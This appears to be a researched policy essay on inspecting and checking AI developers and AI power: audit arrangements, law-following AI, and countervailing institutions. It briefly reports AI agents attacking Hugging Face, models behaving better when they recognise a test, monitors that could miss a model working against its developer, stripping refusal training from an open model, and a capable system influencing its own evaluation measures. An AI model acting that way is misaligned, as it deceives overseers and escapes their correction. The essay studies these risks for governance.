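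Conduct is also a poor guide to harm that can happen only once. A bank's bad lending decisions leave a record that a court can examine, and the court can partly repair the harm. A model that would help build a biological weapon if its inputs suggested that nobody was watching might have a perfect record until it did so. Reading a model's internals is most useful in such cases, because it can reveal that good conduct may not last. Investigators can already learn a great deal about hiring, lending and prices from results, as long as someone can make the company release them.

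### Who inspects the AI developers?

By the autumn of 2026 governments and companies had begun several kinds of inspection, which resemble the older audits to very different degrees.

| Inspection | Who pays | What the inspector can see | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a listed American company | The company | Its financial records | Regulators and investors can sue |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Taxpayers | Documents and the model, on demand | Fines or removal from the market |
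| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | No fixed penalty |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | METR's donors | Internal data and staff interviews | A public report with redactions |

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or withdraw a model. But the law mainly covers models that companies have put on the European market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

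American states have done less. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, makes large developers disclose how much they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. Illinois's SB 315 does require outside audits.

The main federal scheme is voluntary, and nobody can enforce its promises in court. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

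### Who pays the inspector?

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much an inspector's incentives can matter. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report testing a different arrangement at randomly chosen factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories began to pollute less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

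Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, looks more like Gujarat's old system. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, though it wants the money to come from pooled or government funds in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The arrangement grew out of Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside AI companies, the first step of his plan for pacing. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch models in training and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The American Conservative describes this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion, which doesn't quite match the announcement.

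Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that the two agreed in 2025 to train 30,000 people on Claude, and that Accenture sells a security product built on Claude. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for evaluators who have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture does not appear to meet that standard. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from selling most such services to companies they audit.

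METR avoids this problem by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. Its critics point to personal ties instead. The American Conservative objects that METR receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence. METR's reply addresses payment but not friendship or shared opinions. Few people understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, and many of those people have worked with one another, so some ties are hard to avoid. Adding a second inspector with different ties would help more than searching for an inspector who has no ties.

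### What the inspector may see and say

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI too would give evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of the promise. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

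Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors. OpenAI decides which employees the six can interview freely. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

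Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noticed that no assessor can read Slack, where the staff talk to one another. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she told NPR that employees help outsiders find things the outsiders have missed. The Hugging Face incident supports her, because an OpenAI team had seen warning signs in May, and an assessor who could talk only to approved people might never have met that team. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed similarly complained that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things.

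OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also has reason to be cautious, because a stolen model or training method would be valuable to a competitor or a hostile government. But banks and defence contractors have secrets too, and their inspectors do not usually need the company's approval for each interview.

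Good access is of little use to the public if the inspector cannot report what she found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews and concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

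Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a better reason than embarrassment, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the text was cut for that reason. Unlike Senator Wyden, METR could tell the public that something was missing and roughly what it was. Apollo negotiated a similar right with OpenAI, which is not allowed to request cuts only because a finding is unfavourable.

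Inspectors sometimes need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests in which Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. It also describes a plan for "Frontier AI Auditing" with four levels of assurance, from AVERI, an organisation led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. A common scale like this would let the public tell a six-week review from a full audit, even if companies call both "independent assessment".

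### What happens after a bad finding

An auditor who refuses to approve a listed company's accounts can frighten its lenders and bring in the SEC. If Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitors would miss a model working against the company, it can publish a report, but OpenAI does not have to stop using the model. The report may still lead customers to leave, staff to protest, or legislators to hold hearings, but only if they understand it and are willing to act on it.

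Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, which would add a legal penalty. A company could be sued under the Securities Act of 1933 if it tells investors its safeguards work when its own evaluators have found that they don't. But any damages would cover investors' losses on the shares, and people harmed by the model would get nothing from that suit.

California has chosen to sue OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed in November that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over relevant internal messages, including the Slack conversations that none of OpenAI's chosen assessors can read.

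## Could AI systems and new institutions serve as counterweights?

AI agents did much of the reading for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and several proposals would give AI systems a larger role in restraining power. Some would have them refuse unlawful orders or help weaker groups watch stronger ones. Others would change who owns the models or give AI its own role in the separation of powers.

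### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

Civil servants helped defeat Wolfgang Kapp's coup in 1920 by ignoring his orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents that would also refuse illegal orders from anyone, including a head of government. These agents would be loyal to their employers within the law, and would not use illegal means to carry out a legal order. The paper calls an agent without these limits an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its employer into trouble.

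The idea extends an old rule about people who act for others. An employee who commits a crime on his employer's orders is still responsible for it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes O'Keefe and colleagues, who justify the rule on the grounds that employers should not profit by having somebody else do the harm.

O'Keefe and colleagues give a prison example of what could happen without the rule. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. The warden wants to punish him for being rude to a guard, so he forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will usually pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may get nothing. The civil rights law applies only to a "person", the medical staff may not be liable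 because they were deceived, and some states cannot be sued for damages.

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records a disagreement among more than forty scholars in Cambridge about how well lawsuits would restrain companies that use AI agents. But few of them disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials, who can fear prison or disgrace.

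O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want tests before an agent starts work. An agent that failed could not hold a sensitive government job, much as the FBI generally will not hire people with serious convictions. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that the agent must obey the law even when told not to. Courts could also cancel orders that came from a henchman, and the government's agents could refuse to deal with any agent that had not passed the tests.

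Software would differ from human officials in one important way. Suppose ten officials must each approve an illegal plan, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 per cent

Ten copies of the same model will probably all refuse or all obey. Good training could make refusal more reliable than it has ever been among people, but a single training mistake or act of sabotage could remove it from every copy.

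### Who decides what the law is?

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer training AI to follow the law over training it to follow values a company has chosen, partly because elected legislatures make the law and courts settle disputes about it. The constitutions that developers write for their models have neither advantage. But an AI agent may have to decide a question within seconds that courts would argue about for years.

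One answer is for the agent to predict how a court would rule. It would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon, since none of these would make the act legal. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that many rules binding the executive never come before a court, which leaves the agent little to base a prediction on. Judges also disagree, as they did over Anthropic's refusals. Some follow the words of a statute closely and others look to its purpose, so whoever trains the agents would be choosing between these approaches for a whole government.

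A harder problem is that a law can itself be an abuse of power. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own. After that, an official who followed the law was no obstacle to him. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law need not be the only limit on an AI agent. Their proposal would also force a would-be dictator to change the law before he could use AI agents, which would take time and warn his opponents. That would help mainly where the legislature and the courts are still independent.

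An agent could also follow the law too strictly. Lawfare points out that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, and cites a speed camera that Zurich scrapped after it issued millions in fines. But human laws may also allow too much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets.

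Somebody must also check that the training worked. OpenAI's models have improved quickly on law school exams, from no better than a B in 2022 to several A+ grades by the spring of 2025. But these exams don't test whether a model would obey the law, and models may behave better when they recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to. A government that tested its own agents would also be judging itself, so the testers would need to answer to a court or the legislature.

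O'Keefe and colleagues say that developers already instruct their AI agents to follow the law. Compulsory tests for government AI agents are still only a proposal, and waiting for the public to demand them may not work. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until someone could make them safe, and notes that the prediction has not come true.

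### Giving the weaker side its own AI

Courts, legislatures, unions and citizens could use AI systems of their own to keep up with a faster opponent. This is close to Galbraith's countervailing power, with AI systems doing the job that professional buyers did for retail chains. These systems would also improve fire-alarm oversight, because an association could use them to notice a pattern that none of its members could see alone.

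People have already automated part of the work of enforcing rules. In 2022 a court in Munich awarded €100 to a man because a website had passed his internet address to Google when it loaded a font. Others soon used software to find more websites that did this and demanded money from their owners. A privacy rule that regulators had rarely enforced suddenly mattered to small businesses. Berlin prosecutors later investigated two people behind such demands on suspicion of attempted fraud, so automated enforcement can attract people who are mainly interested in the money.

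Some proposals go further and would let AI act directly for citizens. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested personal AI agents that would learn from a member's past behaviour and vote on her behalf in online organisations called DAOs. Few DAO members vote, which leaves decisions to the largest holders of the organisations' tokens. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post from a rival project, describes the same problem but proposes that members cast their own votes in secret. Agents can raise turnout without anyone following the issues more closely, and whoever supplies them might influence thousands of votes.

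### A benefits agency refuses too many claims

An invented case shows how much time AI could save. A benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 20,000 claims a day, and it normally refuses 2,000 of them. One Monday, after a software update, it refuses 5,000. Each claimant receives an ordinary-looking letter and does not know that anything has changed.

A claimants' association asks its members to forward their letters. They account for 200 of Monday's decisions, so it expects about 20 refusals. Chance alone would usually move that number by about

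√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2

The association counts 50 refusals, about seven times that far from normal, so by evening it can be almost certain that something is wrong. Its AI system compares the letters and finds that the extra refusals went to people with seasonal jobs. The agency's software has started to treat their best month's pay as if they earned it every month. The association's AI drafts a lawsuit, and a lawyer checks and files it on Tuesday.

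American courts can "hold unlawful and set aside" an agency's actions, but a judge must first hear from both sides. The table compares how many working days each step might take with and without the association's AI.

| Step | Who acts | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the pattern | Association | 50 | 1 |
| Prepare and file the case | Lawyers | 10 | 1 |
| Order the agency to stop | Judge | 10 | 10 |
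| Carry out the order | Agency officials | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 72 | 14 |
| Wrong refusals at 3,000 a day | | 216,000 | 42,000 |

The association's AI prevents 174,000 wrong refusals. But even if it did its work instantly, the case would take 12 days, and 36,000 people would lose their benefits in the meantime. Almost all the remaining delay comes from the judge and the officials. That delay could grow, because judges will have many more cases to hear if every association can file a lawsuit in a day. The agency's lawyers can use AI too, and may answer with thousands of pages.

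Courts could use AI to sort the letters and check the arithmetic. Letting it issue the order as well would save more time, but then one AI system would be overruling another, and the public would need a check on both. A safer way to save time is to set a limit in advance, as the stock exchanges did. If a law required the agency to hold further refusals once it had sent 3,000 in a day, until an official had looked at a sample, the software would stop on Monday afternoon, before anyone had sued.

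Training the software to follow the law might not have helped here, because the agency's software received no illegal order and might have classed its reading of the income rule as correct. The court could later restore the lost payments, but not the home of someone evicted for missing the rent.

### When both sides rent the same model

If the association's AI runs on the same model as the agency's, it could misread the income rule in the same way and tell the association that the refusals were correct. The jump in numbers would still be there, but the association might accept a wrong explanation for it.

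Using models from different companies would help less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models tended to share errors even across companies, possibly because they learn from similar text.

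Suppose that each of two AI inspectors misses 10 per cent of an agency's errors. If they fail independently, 1 per cent of the errors (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. But if the second misses 60 per cent of the errors that the first misses, 6 per cent (0.1 × 0.6) get past both, which is six times as many. The second inspector is still worth having, because one alone would miss 10 per cent.

Organisations that share a supplier can also fail at the same time. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. If a court, a union and a claimants' association all rented their AI from the company that supplied the government, a single fault could leave no one watching the government. The supplier could also close their accounts.

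The association can protect itself fairly easily by keeping some of its checks simple. Counting refusals needs no language model, and a person who knows the rules can read a random sample of letters. The association would also be safer with a model that nobody could switch off.

### Should more people control capable models?

Buterin made the general argument for spreading control in his essay *Balance of power* (December 2025). Large organisations have always had advantages over small ones, but knowledge used to leak out of them as workers changed jobs and competitors copied products. He thinks this protection is weakening, because a company can now let millions of people use a product without letting any of them study or change it. He wants governments to help knowledge spread, for example by banning contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, or by taxing more closed products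 at higher rates.

In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, Prewitt (2025) describes three ways to spread power over AI and finds a weakness in each. The first is open models, which reduce the leading developers' power only if they stay nearly as good as those developers' own models, and they may not.

The second is public AI, run or controlled by a government. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with published training data and methods, though it was well behind the best commercial models. The United States has a pilot programme that gives researchers computing time, and California's 2025 law on frontier models set up a group to plan a public computing service. Prewitt worries that a state that controlled the leading models would itself become an unaccountable power. The risk would be smaller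 if a public model belonged to a body that ministers could not direct, which is how some countries run their public broadcasters.

The third is collective bargaining over data. Prewitt imagines a national hospital system that pools its medical records under a trusted manager and uses them to build a leading medical model. Like a union, the manager would bargain for everyone and sometimes have to overrule individual members. It would have leverage only if developers could not get similar data elsewhere. Prewitt concedes there have been few major successes so far.

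Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* criticises campaigners who want communities to own their AI. It argues that communities cannot rely on voluntary agreement to pay for the computers, set technical standards or settle disputes between them. It borrows Karl Marx's point against the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that if making something requires a huge central operation, changing the owners will not make the operation small.

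The essay also proposes spreading authority across many bodies rather than creating one central authority. Its model is the irrigation system around Valencia, where farmers' associations share out the water in each canal, and a court that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries settles disputes between them. For AI, many existing bodies could each apply their own form of pressure. A medical board could refuse to certify clinics that used an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge those clinics more, and a public buyer could choose another product. None of them would need a new law. But one reader of the essay commented that taxi drivers asked to judge driverless cars might call them unsafe to save their own jobs.

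Buterin and the Cosmos Institute disagree less than their titles suggest. Both want power spread across many places, and Buterin's plan needs governments to set the rules that let smaller groups survive. Cosmos admits that checks on how people use AI cannot break up the small group of companies that build the most powerful models.

The main argument against spreading those models is that people could misuse them. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who can download a model can remove this training, and no one can recall a model after people have copied it. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed this training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

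A regulator is more likely to hear about a wrong when many people could report it, but a dangerous model is also more likely to be misused when many people hold it. If five companies hold the model and each has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent. If a million people hold it and each has only a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it, that chance is about 63 per cent. Buterin proposes spreading defences as well, such as more secure software and cleaner indoor air to slow a pandemic. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but fitting air filters in every school would take years.

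A weaker group rarely needs the most dangerous model, though. The claimants' association needs one that can read letters and regulations, and an open model a year or two behind the leading models may do that well enough. So governments could encourage open models for such work and still restrict models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The choice is harder in computer security, where defending a hospital may require nearly the same skills as attacking it.

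### Counting AI as an actor

Madison divided power among officials and levels of government. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) would extend that division to some AI systems, treating them as a fourth actor beside the people, the state and private enterprises. It defines an actor as something whose outputs others must treat as decisions and cannot easily get around. On this view, a bank that freezes an account because its fraud software flagged a payment is responding to another actor. A market is not an actor, because no single part of it decides anything.

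They compare AI with corporations, which the law began to treat as actors because people were already negotiating with them and suing them. They do not claim that AI is conscious or should have a person's rights. They ask which of the four actors holds each of five kinds of power: economic power, physical power, formal authority, power over what people know, and power over the stories people believe. They want checks among all four, spread over many institutions as in a federal system. These checks would matter most in cases like the AI-run prison, where there is no responsible official for the law to hold to account.

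Companies might welcome the idea as a way to avoid responsibility for their AI systems. In 2024 Air Canada in effect argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for the wrong advice it had given a grieving passenger about fares. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could correctly answer that a court can treat a company as an actor and still punish its directors. But company law also protects shareholders from most of a company's debts, and developers would probably ask for similar protection.

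A more basic problem with the comparison to Madison is that his system relies on officials who defend their own power, which few people would want an AI system to do. An AI system could have a limited role in checking power, such as warning a court about unusual refusals, but the motive to resist would have to come from the people using it. The four-actor system is still only a proposal.

### Could people supervise an authority far cleverer than they are?

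Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a more extreme case, in which a single AI system far more capable than any human institution has official authority. He generously assumes that the system tries to do its job, has power in only one area, and needs regular renewal, and that human institutions may overrule it or shut it down. Even then, he finds that, for structural reasons, it would fail four of six requirements for acceptable authority.

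| Requirement | What goes wrong | Could better design fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | No, it needs new political theory |
| Freedom from domination | Citizens cannot effectively contest its decisions | No, it needs new political theory |
| Limited scope | It can always show that it would do the next job better | Possibly |
| Resilience | Much depends on one system that may fail | Possibly |

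Rost also sees trouble with the other two requirements, accountability and the ability to correct or shut down the system. The trouble comes partly from technical problems that researchers may yet solve, such as how to read a model's internal workings.

Rost's most useful comparison is with central banks, which also know more than the politicians who supervise them. Legislators can compare inflation with the bank's target, question its governor and eventually replace him. If the bank explains itself badly, they can still use the other two powers. Rost argues that these checks would fail together on an AI system far more capable than its supervisors, because each depends on the supervisors being able to judge the system's work. Two AI inspectors that share a model could also fail together, because both depend on that model.

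This argument is about a system that does not exist, and people may be able to judge more from results than it implies. The claimants' association could see that refusals had more than doubled without understanding the agency's software. Rost answers that a sufficiently capable system could influence the measures people used to judge it. Such influence would be easier with a vague goal such as public well-being than with a count of refusal letters.

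Rost accepts that several rival systems checking one another could change his conclusions. Courts already do something similar when a judge who knows little about engineering hears two engineers who disagree. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI systems argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges were not allowed to read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help. But they lacked only the story, which they would have easily understood. Nobody has shown that debate would help people judge an argument they could not follow even with all the evidence.
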